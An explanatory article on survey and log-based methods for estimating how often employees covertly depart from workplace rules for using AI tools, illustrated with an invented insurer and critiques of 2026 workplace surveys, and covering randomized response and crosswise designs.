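# Measuring covert human noncompliance with AI systems inside organizations

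## What covert noncompliance is and what to count

Covert noncompliance with an AI system means departing from an organization's rules for using or following that system without the organization seeing it. It happens when an employer tells staff to consult an AI tool, or to act on its recommendations unless they can give a reason not to, and some of them quietly do something else. The methods for estimating how often this happens come mainly from the analysis of computer records and from survey research, where researchers have worked for decades on questions that respondents would rather not answer truthfully.

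An employer's log may show that staff accept 97% of the AI's recommendations. They may trust the system, or they may click "accept" just to dismiss the screen. Anyone who wants to know whether humans really oversee the AI, or whether the AI affects decisions at all, has to find out which is true.

The examples from here on use an invented insurer with 1,200 claims handlers, who each decide about 500 claims a year, or about 600,000 in all. For every claim, the handler types the facts into a form, and an AI system recommends paying, refusing or investigating. The company requires handlers to enter the facts as they appear in the file, open the recommendation before deciding, and then either accept it or press an override button and type a reason. Payments go out through an older, separate system. The AI went live exactly one year ago.

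### Four ways of departing from the rules

An *override* means deciding or acting differently from what the AI recommended. The insurer allows overrides, which handlers record with the button. A *silent override* is one that isn't recorded. Suppose the AI recommends investigating a theft claim, but the handler believes the claimant. He clicks "accept", opens an investigation, closes it twenty minutes later without phoning anyone, and pays the claim. The AI's log records this as agreement.

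*Bypass* means doing a task without the AI when the rules require using it. For example, an insurance claims handler settles a burst-pipe claim over the phone without the AI, then files it under the code for claims that arrived during a system outage.

*Faked use* is activity a person generates in an AI tool only to look compliant. For example, a claims handler might decide his ten claims for the week from the files alone, then open all ten AI recommendations in a row on Friday afternoon, after the decision letters have gone out. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) documents a large-scale case using query logs from a Chinese medical-device company. The company required about 5,000 employees to send at least 200 queries a month to an internal AI assistant. Of their queries, 31% were repeats or had nothing to do with work.

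*Input manipulation* means changing an AI's input to get the answer the person wants. The insurer's handlers have noticed that the AI recommends an investigation for nearly every claim above $5,000, so one of them enters a $5,200 loss as $4,900. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025), which draws on two years of ethnography and 16 interviews, describes a similar practice in Amazon warehouses. One worker printed the barcodes of shelves and items and scanned them at her cart instead of walking to each shelf, which raised her measured pick rate. The warehouse software directs and times workers rather than advising them on decisions, but she, like the handler, could not change the algorithm and changed its input instead.

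One person can do several of these things. The Friday handler bypassed the AI on ten claims and then faked ten consultations. Researchers have to decide before counting whether that makes ten cases or twenty. Counting each act separately is usually cleaner, because different methods detect different acts.

### What falls outside

A handler who presses the override button and types "police report confirms the burglary" is using discretion the rules allow. If another handler tells his manager that he will not use the system, he is refusing openly. The manager may discipline him, but doesn't need statistics to identify him.

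Honest error is harder to distinguish from covert noncompliance. Someone who types $4,900 for a loss of $9,400 has given the AI a false input, and a single record cannot show whether he meant to. Many records together can help, since typing errors should land on both sides of $5,000 and deliberate changes only below it. Misunderstood rules are a separate problem, because a handler who wrongly believes that claims under $500 are exempt will sincerely answer that she has never skipped the AI.

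In large organizations, branches can enforce different versions of the same rule. Headquarters at the company that Gong and colleagues studied later cut the target from 200 queries to 100, but announced the change in a memo that some branches treated as a guideline. Nineteen branches switched at once, and 15 were still enforcing the old target in December. An employee with 120 queries therefore met the target in some branches and missed it in others, and the screen showed the running count but not the target.

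The count also excludes unexamined approval, in which a person accepts a recommendation without checking it. The person failed to review the recommendation but still followed it.

### Why the count should not presume blame

A silent override can let through a fraudulent claim, or a valid one that the AI would have refused. Evidence from real and simulated workplaces shows that overrides can do harm or good, and some of it casts doubt on the rule being broken.

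When branches of the medical-device company moved to the lower target, queries fell by about 30%, and repeated or off-task queries accounted for about 90% of the drop. Sales staff's monthly sales rose by 7%. Gong and colleagues could compare branches that switched at different times, which makes this better evidence than a simple before-and-after comparison. Much of the faked use seems to have come from a badly chosen target, and it took up time that staff could have spent on customers.

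In a laboratory experiment reported in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm* (2025), an algorithm recommended prices that would have led to collusion if participants had followed them. Participants often departed from the recommendations, more often by setting lower prices than higher ones, and prices stayed below those in markets without the algorithm. They were free to ignore the algorithm, so this was not strictly noncompliance. But a departure that frustrates a system's owner can benefit people outside the firm.

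How people view noncompliance also depends on their position in the hierarchy. According to *From Tool to Agent* (2026), managers saw noncompliance with AI-directed work as a disruption of interdependent tasks, while workers tended to consider the AI's output in relation to their immediate task.

Secrecy does harm even when the handler is right. In the insurer's log, a human then appears to have agreed with the AI's mistake, and the people who audit or retrain the AI will use that log. It makes sense to first estimate how often people depart from the rules, then judge from the files how many of those departures were mistakes.

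### Why people hide it

*When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) sets out four conditions that must all hold before someone misreports because a question is sensitive. The respondent has an audience in mind, believes that this audience could learn or guess the answer, thinks it prefers one answer, and expects bad consequences for giving another. The paper includes employers among the possible audiences. At the insurer, a handler filling in a staff survey thinks of the claims director, doubts that the survey is anonymous, knows that the director championed the AI, and has a contract up for renewal. If any one of these conditions were missing, she would not have this reason to lie, though she might still misremember.

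Noncompliance can lead to formal sanctions. The medical-device company warned employees the first time they missed the target and fined them 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay, if they kept missing it. One worker Cheon and Erickson interviewed had friends whom Amazon fired on the spot after catching them in the break room while they were clocked in.

Fear of losing their jobs can lead people to avoid AI or to overstate how much they use it. Gong and colleagues list this fear among the reasons for avoiding AI, along with settled routines and the effort of learning a new tool. An employee who shows what the AI can do may be helping to justify her own replacement. *Faking it* (McEachran, 2026) reports a survey of 1,000 US workers by the workforce analytics firm Visier, in which 48% admitted exaggerating their AI use or expertise to colleagues or leaders and 24% named job losses among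 their top concerns. Visier's head of research said that such exaggeration is more likely where employers have set mandates.

Professional pride is a less obvious motive. A handler with twenty years' experience may not want to admit that she needs the AI, or that she obeyed it when she knew better. Concern about how relying on AI looks to others can change what people do as well as what they report. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2026) found that freelancers took AI advice less often when an evaluator could see them taking it, apparently because they feared seeming unsure of their own judgment.

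### Hiding use and hiding non-use

Much of the published evidence on concealment concerns people who hide that they use AI. The office workers in *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026) hid signs of AI use because they expected others to think less of them for it. *The Fabricated Front* (2026) quotes a worker who, without telling colleagues, gave an AI samples of their own written observations so that its text would pass as theirs. The insurer has the opposite problem, so what people hide depends heavily on the setting.

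Where management or colleagues are keen on AI, people may instead conceal their failures with it. In *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026), a lecturer would not tell colleagues who adored AI about a failed experiment with it. In other places, people may have little to hide. *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (2026) detected no penalty for disclosed AI assistance among code reviewers for whom such tools were routine, although Gai and colleagues had earlier found one where only 41% of reviewers had adopted AI.

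The pressure can also reverse within months. "Tokenmaxxing", running up AI use for its own sake, was a corporate fad reaching its limits by July 2026 as costs rose without a matching gain in productivity, according to ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades* (2026). Staff who inflated their AI use in spring might have had reason to understate it by autumn.

All this bears on a direct question because it fixes the direction of the error. Blair and colleagues write π* for the true share of people who did the act and π for the share who say so when asked. The bias is the difference:

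δ = π − π*

A positive δ means over-reporting. American election surveys have long overstated turnout, by 10 to 15 percentage points in the earliest studies. A negative δ means under-reporting, as with illegal drugs, where 30 to 70% of clinically confirmed users deny or understate their use. If a share *f* of those who did the act deny it, and a share *g* of those who did not do it claim that they did, then

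π = π*(1 − f) + (1 − π*)g

At an insurer with a strict mandate, *g* is probably near zero and *f* is not, so asking employees directly about bypass underestimates it. Where people see working without the AI as a sign of skill, *g* may be the larger problem.

Overreporting and underreporting can occur in the same company. Suppose the insurer has two offices of 600 handlers each, and 180 handlers (30%) in each office bypassed the AI last month. In the northern office, senior people boast of managing without the AI, so 84 of the 420 handlers who complied falsely claim to have bypassed it, and 264 (44%) report a bypass. In the southern office, where the director works, 84 of the 180 who bypassed it deny it, and 96 (16%) report a bypass. Across both offices, 360 of 1,200 handlers report a bypass, which matches the true rate of 30% even though each office's figure is off by 14 percentage points.

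Hatz and Randahl (2024) simulated surveys of this kind in *When Sensitivity Bias Varies Across Subgroups* and found that opposite errors can cancel out, leading a researcher to conclude that the question was not sensitive. They advise considering which direction each group's answers would be biased before collecting the data, and then analyzing those groups separately.

### Writing down the quantity

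Before choosing a method, whoever runs the measurement should write one sentence stating what it is meant to estimate. The sentence has to specify the act, the people, the period and the denominator. For the insurer, it might be "the share of handlers employed throughout March who, at least once in March, accepted a recommendation on screen and then settled the claim differently." Measuring claims instead of handlers would require a different sentence, such as "the share of all claims decided in March on which a handler accepted the recommendation on screen and then settled the claim differently."

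*Person prevalence* is the share of people who engaged in covert noncompliance at least once in a stated period. *Decision frequency* is the share of decisions or tasks on which it occurred.

Suppose that since the launch 360 of the 1,200 handlers have silently overridden the AI at least once, and that they did so on 6,000 of the 600,000 decisions. Person prevalence is 360/1,200, or 30%. Decision frequency is 6,000/600,000, or 1%. With equal caseloads a simple product links them:

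decision frequency = person prevalence × average share of decisions affected among those who did it

Here that is 0.30 × 0.033 = 0.01. Handlers who ever silently override the AI do so on about one decision in thirty, or 17 times a year.

The director needs the 30% to judge how many of her staff are unconvinced by the rule, and whether the problem is a few people or the rule itself. She needs the 1% to judge how many claimants got a different outcome from the one in the log. If the log shows 97% acceptance, silent overrides lower the true figure to 96%, which is little cause for concern.

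Neither number can replace the other. Twelve handlers who override every recommendation would also produce 6,000 affected decisions, with a person prevalence of 1%. If instead every handler had an independent 1% chance of a silent override on each decision, the share with at least one would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99.3%, over a year of 500 decisions, and 9.6% over a week of ten. Person prevalence therefore rises as the period gets longer, even when nobody's behavior changes.

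*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports a gap of this kind between the share of people and the share of acts. The study linked the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users to their records on Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in online studies. Of these workers, 68.4% had used ChatGPT on a submission at least once, but it appeared in only 1.00% of their 712,930 submissions. About 5% of the group, 21 workers, accounted for 64% of the affected submissions. The study measured use of AI, often with no known rule against it, rather than refusal to use it, but the difference between counting people and counting acts applies to refusal too.

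With the same concentration at the insurer, 60 handlers would account for 3,840 of the 6,000 silent overrides, or 64 each, and the other 300 for about seven each. A director who had heard only the 30% figure would probably order training for everyone. Talking with those 60 handlers might do more, but a survey that protects anonymity is designed to keep her from identifying them.

The choice of denominator can change a figure just as much. If the AI recommends refusing 60,000 claims a year and all the silent overrides occur among those claims, the same 6,000 decisions are 1% of all claims and 10% of recommended refusals. The 10% figure is a better guide to what handlers object to.

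Published numbers often leave one of the four elements open. *Most of you are rejecting AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that more than 54% of workers had bypassed their company's AI tools in the past 30 days. This is a person prevalence, and it doesn't measure how many tasks they did by hand or whether their employers minded. Visier's 48% combines exaggerated use with exaggerated expertise, and only the exaggerated use is close to faked use as defined here. Sehgal and colleagues asked survey participants whether they had ever used an AI tool to help complete a study, and they note that this item therefore measures assistance of any kind, permitted or not.

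### Bias, sampling error and wrong classifications

*Bias* is error that pushes an estimate in one direction and does not shrink as the sample grows. *Sampling error* is the chance difference that comes from asking some people and not others. Suppose the insurer questions 400 handlers picked at random, all of them honest, and 120 report a silent override. The estimate *p* is 30%, and its standard error, the typical size of the chance difference, is

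√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.30 × 0.70/400) = 0.023

A *95% confidence interval* runs about 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, here from 25.5% to 34.5%. If the insurer drew many samples and computed an interval from each in this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. (The formula assumes a very large workforce. Since 400 is a third of all the handlers, the real margin is somewhat smaller, about 3.7 points instead of 4.5.)

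If half of the handlers with something to admit deny it, the survey finds 60 instead of 120. The estimate falls to 15%, and the same formula gives an interval of 11.5% to 18.5%, which is narrower than before but far from the true rate. Questioning all 1,200 handlers would remove the sampling error but leave the estimate at 15%. Confidence intervals account only for sampling error, which is easy to forget when a report prints them to one decimal place.

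Intervals for decision frequency should account for the similarity between decisions by the same person. If Sehgal and colleagues had treated their 712,930 submissions as independent, the interval around 1.00% would have been 0.98% to 1.02%. They resampled whole workers instead and got 0.72% to 1.32%. The interval was wider because a small number of workers accounted for most of the cases, which made the effective sample much smaller than the number of submissions.

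A *false positive* is a person or decision wrongly counted as a case, and a *false negative* is a real case that the method misses, such as a handler who denies a silent override. False positives do the most damage when the act is rare. Suppose software compares the insurer's AI log with its payments and flags every mismatch. It catches 90% of silent overrides, but also flags 1% of ordinary decisions, for example because new evidence came in after the recommendation. If 6,000 of 600,000 decisions are silent overrides, the software flags 5,400 of them and 5,940 ordinary decisions. This gives an estimated frequency of 1.9%, almost double the true 1%. More than half of the flagged decisions are ordinary ones, so it would be reckless to discipline a handler over one flag. If silent overrides made up 30% of decisions, the same software would give an estimate of 27.7%, which is close enough for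 most purposes.

### Which methods can detect which act

The survey methods differ in how they protect the respondent. A direct question offers only a promise of confidentiality. In randomized response, a chance device whose result only the respondent sees adds noise to each answer. In hard garbling, the survey system changes a random share of "no" answers to "yes". In a list experiment, people report only how many statements on a list are true of them, and a random half see one extra, sensitive statement. All these methods can cover any act that people know they have committed, and they normally yield person prevalence.

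System logs are better suited to measuring decision frequency. They can show bunching, an excess of people or cases right at a threshold that matters to the people involved, such as a quota or the insurer's $5,000. Planted test cases are ones the organization inserts with an AI recommendation it knows is wrong, to see whether the reviewer catches the error.

| Act | Survey methods | System logs | Planted test cases |
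|---|---|---|---|
| Silent override | Yes | Yes, if records of the final outcome exist | Yes, if the tester sees the final outcome |
| Bypass | Yes | Yes, where every task should leave a consultation | Rarely |
| Faked use | Yes | Yes, from timing, repetition and bunching | No |
| Input manipulation | Yes | Partly, from bunching and comparison with source documents | Partly, since the tester knows the true facts |
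| Unexamined approval (counted separately) | Poorly, since people may not notice that they failed to check | Poorly, from time spent on the screen | Yes |

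## Asking staff directly

The cheapest way for the insurer's director to find out whether handlers silently override the AI is to ask them. A direct question is easy to understand. For a given number of respondents it also has a smaller sampling error than randomized response or a list experiment, because those methods protect people by adding noise. The trouble is bias. An indirect method has to remove more bias than its noise costs, and the usual way to put the two on one scale is the root mean squared error:

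√(bias² + standard error²)

Suppose again that 30% of handlers have silently overridden the AI and that the insurer questions 400 of them. An indirect method would give an unbiased estimate with a standard error of 5 percentage points. If half of the handlers who overrode the AI deny it, the direct question has a bias of 15 points and a total error of 15.1, so the indirect method is far better. If only one in ten denies it, the direct question's total error is 3.7 points and it is more accurate than the indirect method. The choice of method therefore depends on how many people lie when asked directly, and the insurer can't learn that from their answers to the direct question.

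### What the 2026 surveys asked

Companies with something to promote paid for all four of the 2026 surveys below. Writer sells a platform for building and supervising AI agents, and ran its survey with the research firm Workplace Intelligence. WalkMe, owned by the software company SAP, sells software that guides employees through other programs on screen. It ran two surveys, a 14-country study published in *Enterprises Lose 51 Workdays Per Employee to Technology Friction Annually* (2026) and a US study published in *The AI Confidence Trap* (2026). Omni Calculator, which runs a website of free calculators, published the fourth, *1 in 4 Workers Secretly Avoid AI at Work (2026 Survey)* (2026). It has no workplace AI to sell, but it asks anyone who shares its findings to link to its site.

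| Survey | Who answered | Act | Recall period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writer | 1,200 employees in the US and Europe who use generative AI at work, December 2025 to January 2026 | "Sabotaging" the company's AI strategy | None given | 29% |
| WalkMe, 14 countries | 2,050 office and hybrid workers at enterprises with at least 1,000 employees | Bypassing AI tools and doing the task manually | At least once in the past 30 days | 54% |
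| WalkMe, US | 2,037 working adults who use AI on the job, June 2026 | Pretending to be more skilled with AI than they are | None given | 33% |
| Omni Calculator | 918 employed US adults recruited through Prolific, June 2026 | Claiming AI use for work done by hand | Ever | 10% |

Omni published its questions. Its 10% figure comes from asking whether respondents had ever "told someone at work that you used AI for a task" they had done themselves. WalkMe and Writer described the answers in their releases without quoting the questions.

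WalkMe presented its 54% as "outright rejection" of AI. Lichtenberg added the 33% who had not used AI at all and described roughly eight in ten workers as avoiding or actively rejecting it. But a single task done by hand in a month puts someone in the 54%. A worker who has one suitable task each working day, and does 5% of these tasks without AI, has about a 68% chance of doing at least one by hand in a month of 22 working days.

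Omni asked about nearly the same act over a much longer period, yet a smaller share of its respondents, 45%, said they had ever avoided an AI tool and done the task by hand. A longer period cannot lower the share of the same people who have done something, so the difference must come from the samples, the question wording or how people answered.

Omni also found that 26% had at some time avoided or refused AI for a work task without telling their manager or team. This is the closest of these figures to covert noncompliance, but many of the 26% probably broke no rule. Only 4% of respondents said their workplace required AI, although 22% had official tools they were expected to use. Senior leaders were about twice as likely as staff without management duties to say they had secretly avoided or refused AI, 40% against 19%.

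WalkMe's US study is mostly about how workers present their AI skills and use. Pretending to be skilled is similar to faking use but requires no activity in any tool, and the 32.5% who had passed off AI-generated work as their own were hiding use, not refusal. In 2025, 45.2% admitted that they had faked knowledge of AI in a meeting, but a year later only 28.3% did. SAP (2025) gives the earlier sample as 1,000, so the drop is much too large to be sampling error. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Workers are lying less about AI*, interpreted it as a fall in lying, but workers may instead have become less willing to admit to pretending. If everyone told the truth in 2025 and the real share then stayed at 45.2%, WalkMe would still have got 28.3% if 37% of the pretenders had begun to deny it. The mix of people who use AI at work may also have changed.

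Similar questions can produce very different figures. GCheck's *63% of Workers Admit to Exaggerating AI Skills* (2026) reported almost double WalkMe's 33%, though it came out just a month before WalkMe began collecting answers. GCheck sells background checks, and its release uses the result to argue that employers should verify skills. Visier's figure was 48%, which covered exaggerated use as well as expertise.

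### Inside Writer's 29%

Writer's figure sounds the most like covert resistance. According to its release, 29% of employees admit to "sabotaging" their employer's plans for AI. The examples it gives are putting company data into public AI tools, working with tools the employer hasn't approved, and declining to use AI at all. ITPro's *How to prevent employees from sabotaging AI rollouts* adds opting out of AI training and ignoring company guidelines.

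The previous wave, a December 2024 survey of 800 employees by Writer and Workplace Intelligence, has a breakdown by act. Writer's *Generative AI adoption in the enterprise* (2025) put the total at 31%. The most common act was entering company information into an unapproved AI tool (27%), followed by using tools the employer did not permit (20%) and not reporting a known AI security leak (16%). The acts closest to resistance were the least common. About one in ten employees reported tampering with performance metrics to make AI look bad, deliberately producing poor output, refusing AI tools or outputs, or refusing training. It is unclear from the report whether this figure applies to each act or to all of them together.

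If these are shares of all employees and the 31% covers everyone who did any of the acts, at most 4% of employees were "saboteurs" who had not put company data into an unapproved AI tool. Someone who pastes a customer's letter into a chatbot for a summary has broken a data rule but isn't really resisting AI. If as many as 10% of employees refused AI tools or outputs, at least six in ten of them had also put company data into an unapproved tool.

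The 2026 figures are even less consistent. Writer's *Enterprise AI adoption in 2026* (2026) reports that 35% of employees have entered proprietary information into public AI tools, but it counts only 29% as saboteurs, although the release gives this act as its first example of sabotage. Respondents may have ticked the act only if they thought of it as sabotage, or the two questions may have described it differently.

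Some of the remaining acts need not be covert. For example, an employee can refuse training in an email to her manager. Writer surveyed only employees who already used generative AI at work, so the sample leaves out the most determined resisters. The drop from 31% to 29% is weak evidence of a trend, because the first survey covered only the US and each figure has a margin of error of about three points.

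Writer benefits if executives find the 29% figure alarming. In its release, the company warns that 76% of executives see employee sabotage as a serious threat, then recommends enterprise platforms with "full IT supervision and control". Angelo (2026) led *Gen Z workers are so fearful AI will take their job* with fear of replacement, but only 30% of the self-declared saboteurs gave that reason, about 9% of the employees surveyed. The 29% is best read as the share of AI-using employees who accepted a loaded description of a mix of acts, most of which probably involve using AI too much rather than too little.

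### Why direct answers go wrong

People who fear exposure may deny what they have done when asked directly. *Early Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Computing Education* (2024), a survey of computing students, names fear of repercussions as its main limitation, even though the survey collected no identifying information with the answers. In *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, Nguyen and Goto (2024) found that Vietnamese undergraduates concealed cheating with AI when asked directly, and a list experiment put the rate almost three times as high. Both studies concern hidden use of AI, so they are evidence about how people answer direct questions, but not about how often people secretly refuse to use AI.

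Forgetting also leads staff to underreport noncompliance, and a promise of anonymity doesn't prevent this. Indeemo's *Why nobody can tell you how they use AI*, a blog post by a research-software company, argues that opening a chat window is too routine to remember. This is a proposed explanation, not a measured effect, but it seems even more plausible for *not* opening one. A handler who settled 500 claims in a year, including one without the AI in February, will probably not remember that one in November.

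Vague terms can cause larger errors than either. *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) examines why surveys of US workers put AI use on the job at 35% to 40% while the main survey of firms had only 5% to 7% of businesses using it, and attributes the gap mostly to how the surveys ask. "Bypassing" AI is a much vaguer term than "using" it, and could mean ignoring a recommendation, using a different chatbot or writing one email unaided.

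Then there are the people who never reply. Even if all answers are honest, the resulting error is

bias = share who don't answer × (rate among those who answer − rate among those who don't)

Suppose the insurer writes to all 1,200 handlers and 400 reply. If 20% of those who reply have silently overridden the AI, compared with 35% of the rest, the survey gives a rate of 20% when the true rate is 30%.

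A student survey shows how much an estimate can depend on missing answers. Contractor and Reyes (2025), in *Generative AI in Higher Education*, invited all 2,760 students at Middlebury College in Vermont and analyzed 634 responses. After weighting by field of study, they found that 82.7% had used generative AI that semester. The rate in a separate student-run survey was 85.2%, which is reassuring, but that survey also relied on volunteers. If none of the students missing from the analysis used AI, the true rate would be about 19%, and if all of them did, it would be about 96%. Neither extreme is likely, but the ordinary confidence interval doesn't include the uncertainty from missing answers.

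Careless answers matter most when the act is rare. If a share *c* of respondents answer without reading and say yes with probability *h*, and everyone else is honest, then

π = (1 − c)π* + ch

Careless answers can greatly inflate the estimate for a rare act. Suppose only 12 of the insurer's 1,200 handlers have committed the act, a true rate of 1%. If 3% of handlers click at random and half of those say yes, the survey gives 2.5%, and about three in five of the apparent admissions come from random clicking. At a true rate of 30%, the same carelessness gives 30.6%, a difference nobody would notice. People who answer as a joke distort the estimate more, since they may choose the most outrageous option every time.

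Omni Calculator removed 43 of its 961 respondents, about 4%, for failing an attention check. About 4% of the remaining respondents ticked "saying they used AI when they hadn't" in a list of behaviors. A single check is unlikely to catch every inattentive respondent, so some of those ticks may be careless answers.

### Asking about colleagues instead

People who won't admit to something may still say that others do it. Ling, Kale and Imas (2026), in *Underreporting of AI Use*, used this idea to look for social desirability bias after noticing that surveys of AI use in the same setting could disagree by up to 40 percentage points. Their study concerns students who may be hiding AI use, so it tests the method but doesn't measure how common refusal is.

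In an anonymous survey, 338 undergraduates at the University of Chicago reported whether they used AI and on how many days a week, then answered the same questions about their peers. About 60% said they used AI themselves, compared with about 90% for peers. Imas told Chicago Booth Review (*Why Students Lie About Using AI*, 2025) that the median answer for peers was four to five days a week, while students' most common answer for themselves was zero to one.

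The respondents belong to the same student body as their peers, so the two sets of answers should agree on average. They didn't, so Ling and colleagues described the gap to a second group of 98 undergraduates and asked them to explain it. These students mostly cited shame. According to The Hechinger Report, they said that admitting AI use was like admitting you are lazy or can't do the coursework alone, and one thought people feared expulsion. Imas concluded that the true figure was much closer to 90% than to 60%, but acknowledged that he had no record of what students actually did.

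Peer reports may be too high, though. Students see ChatGPT open on laptops around them, and a few heavy users can make its use look universal, as one respondent in the second survey suggested. Public health researchers have found that students also often overestimate their peers' drinking, drug use and casual sex. The second survey can't show whether the peer reports were too high, because its respondents could judge other people's honesty no better than the first group could.

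The wording of the question may also create part of the gap. The Hechinger Report describes the 90% as the share of students who believed that the *average* student uses AI. If 60% of students used AI and everyone knew that, every respondent could say that the average student uses it, and truthful answers would produce 100% for peers and 60% for themselves. The answers in days per week are less affected by this problem, though they have the same visibility problem.

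Contractor and Reyes surveyed Middlebury students in the same winter and found a much smaller gap. 59% of students said they used AI at least a few times a month, and on average students guessed that 64.5% of their peers used it regularly. The questions differ from Chicago's, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the 30-point gap can't be used as a fixed correction for other surveys.

Imas expects the bias to reverse in a workplace that encourages AI, with people overstating their own use. At the insurer, handlers would then attribute more bypass to colleagues than to themselves. But a silent override looks like an ordinary payment to colleagues, so they may know of it only through rumor. It would be better to ask each handler how many of the five people she works with most closely have made silent overrides, which at least gives a share to compare with the direct answers. A large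 gap would be a reason to distrust the direct answers, but the director still wouldn't know the true rate.

### Writing a better question

The insurer could reasonably ask staff, "In the past 30 days, did you accept the system's recommendation on a claim and then settle the claim differently?" Asking those who say yes "On about how many claims?" gives a rough estimate of how often claims are settled this way.

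A direct question covers one act. The best evidence for asking this way comes from Omni's survey, in which the same people answered about nearly the same act twice. In a list of behaviors, 4% ticked an item saying they had claimed to use AI when they hadn't. When the act had its own question, 10% admitted it, so at least 50 of the 918 respondents said yes to the separate question without ticking the item in the list. The list referred to times when AI was available or encouraged, which may explain some of the difference, but people also tend to skim lists.

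The case for a short recall period rests mainly on how memory works, since none of these sponsors reports asking the same people about two different periods. A shorter period also changes the quantity being measured. If the insurer's 360 silent overriders each silently override about one decision in thirty, the share of all handlers with at least one case is 30% over the year, about 23% over a month and about 9% over a week. Thirty days seems a fair compromise for an act this frequent, but it would miss most of the people who do something only once a year.

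Neutral wording describes the act without calling it an offense. In Writer's 2026 figures, more employees reported putting proprietary information into public tools than said they were sabotaging anything. Wording may explain the gap, but the two questions may also have differed in other ways. The insurer should avoid "ignored", "failed to" and "workaround", as well as an introduction so sympathetic that handlers claim overrides they never made.

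The argument for using an outside survey team comes from Blair and colleagues' conditions for misreporting. A handler has less reason to lie if she believes the claims director will never see her answer. Hiring an agency therefore does little if staff think it passes their names back to their employer. WalkMe used outside agencies for both of its surveys, so we can't tell from its results what an in-house team would have found.

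Self-completion also removes the interviewer as an audience. In survey research generally, people admit more drug use and other sensitive behavior on a form they fill in themselves than to an interviewer. Self-completion doesn't remove the wish to think well of oneself, which Imas considers part of the problem with asking about AI use, and the Chicago students may have understated their use even in an anonymous survey. At the insurer, handlers should at least be able to answer alone and on their own phones, rather than in a team meeting with their manager.

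## Randomized response

A handler who admits noncompliance in a survey puts that admission on record, even if she fills in the survey alone on her own phone. Randomized response avoids this by letting chance decide part of the answer. The survey team can't tell from her answer what she did, but it knows the odds and can use them to estimate how common noncompliance is in the whole group.

*Randomized Response* (Warner, 1965) proposed giving each interviewer a spinner that points to the letter A with probability *p* and to B otherwise. The respondent spins it out of the interviewer's sight and reports only whether it points to the letter of her own group. The insurer could do the same with a bag of cards. Three quarters of them read "In the past 30 days I have changed a claim's details to get a different recommendation", and the rest read "In the past 30 days I have not changed a claim's details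 to get a different recommendation". A handler draws a card, answers "true" or "false" and puts the card back. Some handlers will answer "true" whether or not they manipulated an input.

If λ is the share of "true" answers, the true share π* can be estimated as

estimate = (λ + p − 1)/(2p − 1)

With *p* = 0.75 and 35% answering "true", this gives 0.10/0.50, or 20%. The variance of the estimate, which is the square of its standard error, is

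variance = π*(1 − π*)/n + p(1 − p)/(n(2p − 1)²)

If everyone answered a direct question honestly, the estimate would have a variance of *π*(1 − *π*)/*n*. The spinner adds variance, which grows without limit as *p* approaches 0.5, where everyone is equally likely to answer "true" and the answers carry no information. In Warner's example, half the population belongs to the sensitive group. A standard error of 5 points then requires about 400 respondents using a spinner with *p* = 0.75, compared with 100 honest direct answers.

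Warner argued that randomized response is more accurate than direct questioning, despite the added noise, when enough people would lie if asked directly. In one of his comparisons, 60% of the population belongs to the sensitive group, a tenth of them deny it when asked directly, and the survey has 1,000 respondents. With *p* = 0.7, the mean squared error of randomized response is only 40% of the direct question's. With *p* = 0.6, it is 62% larger than the direct question's, but doubling the sample makes randomized response more accurate even then. All these comparisons assume that everyone who uses the spinner tells the truth. Warner left that assumption to be tested empirically, and the results have been discouraging.

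### Forced responses, unrelated questions and the crosswise model

Later researchers looked for instructions that people would find easier to follow or trust. The algebra is the same for every design. Let *a* be the chance that someone who did the act gives the answer the survey counts, and *b* the chance that someone who didn't do it gives that answer. The survey team knows both from the design, so

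estimate = (λ − b)/(a − b)

standard error = √(λ(1 − λ)/n)/|a − b|

In *forced response*, the device tells some people to answer truthfully and others to say "yes" or "no" whatever the truth is. If *y* is the chance of a forced yes and *z* the chance of a forced no, then *a* = 1 − *z* and *b* = *y*:

estimate = (λ − y)/(1 − y − z)

standard error = √(λ(1 − λ)/n)/(1 − y − z)

In the *unrelated-question* design, the device sends some people to a harmless question instead, so nobody has to give an answer that is false. Höglinger and Jann, in *More is not always better*, asked respondents to think of an acquaintance's house number. If its first digit was 1 to 5, they answered the sensitive question, and otherwise they answered a question about their mother's birthday. First digits follow a known pattern, Benford's law, under which 77.8% of house numbers start with 1 to 5. If *u* is the chance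 of getting the harmless question and *q* the share of people who would say yes to it, then

estimate = (λ − uq)/(1 − u)

standard error = √(λ(1 − λ)/n)/(1 − u)

The *crosswise model* needs no device at all. A handler reads two statements, such as "In the past 30 days I have changed a claim's details to get a different recommendation" and "My mother was born between January 1 and February 24". She doesn't answer either one. She reports only whether her two answers would be the same (both true or both false) or different. If λ is now the share answering "same", and *q* is the share of people for whom the harmless statement is true, then

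estimate = (λ + q − 1)/(2q − 1)

standard error = √(λ(1 − λ)/n)/|2q − 1|

That range covers about 15% of the year. If 71% of handlers answer "same", the estimate is (0.71 + 0.15 − 1)/(0.30 − 1), or 20%. This is Warner's formula with a birthday in place of the spinner. It assumes the harmless fact is unrelated to the sensitive one, which is reasonable for birthdays.

An employer has to choose the harmless fact more carefully than a university would. The personnel department knows every handler's own birthday and address, so a question about either would not protect anyone. A mother's birthday or an acquaintance's house number is safer.

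The crosswise model also has no obviously safe answer. In forced response, a nervous person can always say "no". With the crosswise model, she would have to work out whether "same" or "different" looks more innocent. If 15% of people have the harmless trait, "same" looks more innocent, but few people will do that calculation.

### A worked example

Suppose 600 handlers each roll a die in private before answering the question about changing a claim's details. Those who roll a 1 say "yes" and those who roll a 6 say "no", whatever they have done. Everyone else tells the truth. Each handler therefore has a 2/3 chance of having to answer truthfully and a 1/6 chance of each forced answer.

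If 180 handlers (30%) say yes, then

estimate = (0.30 − 1/6)/(2/3) = 0.20

standard error = √(0.30 × 0.70/600)/(2/3) = 0.028

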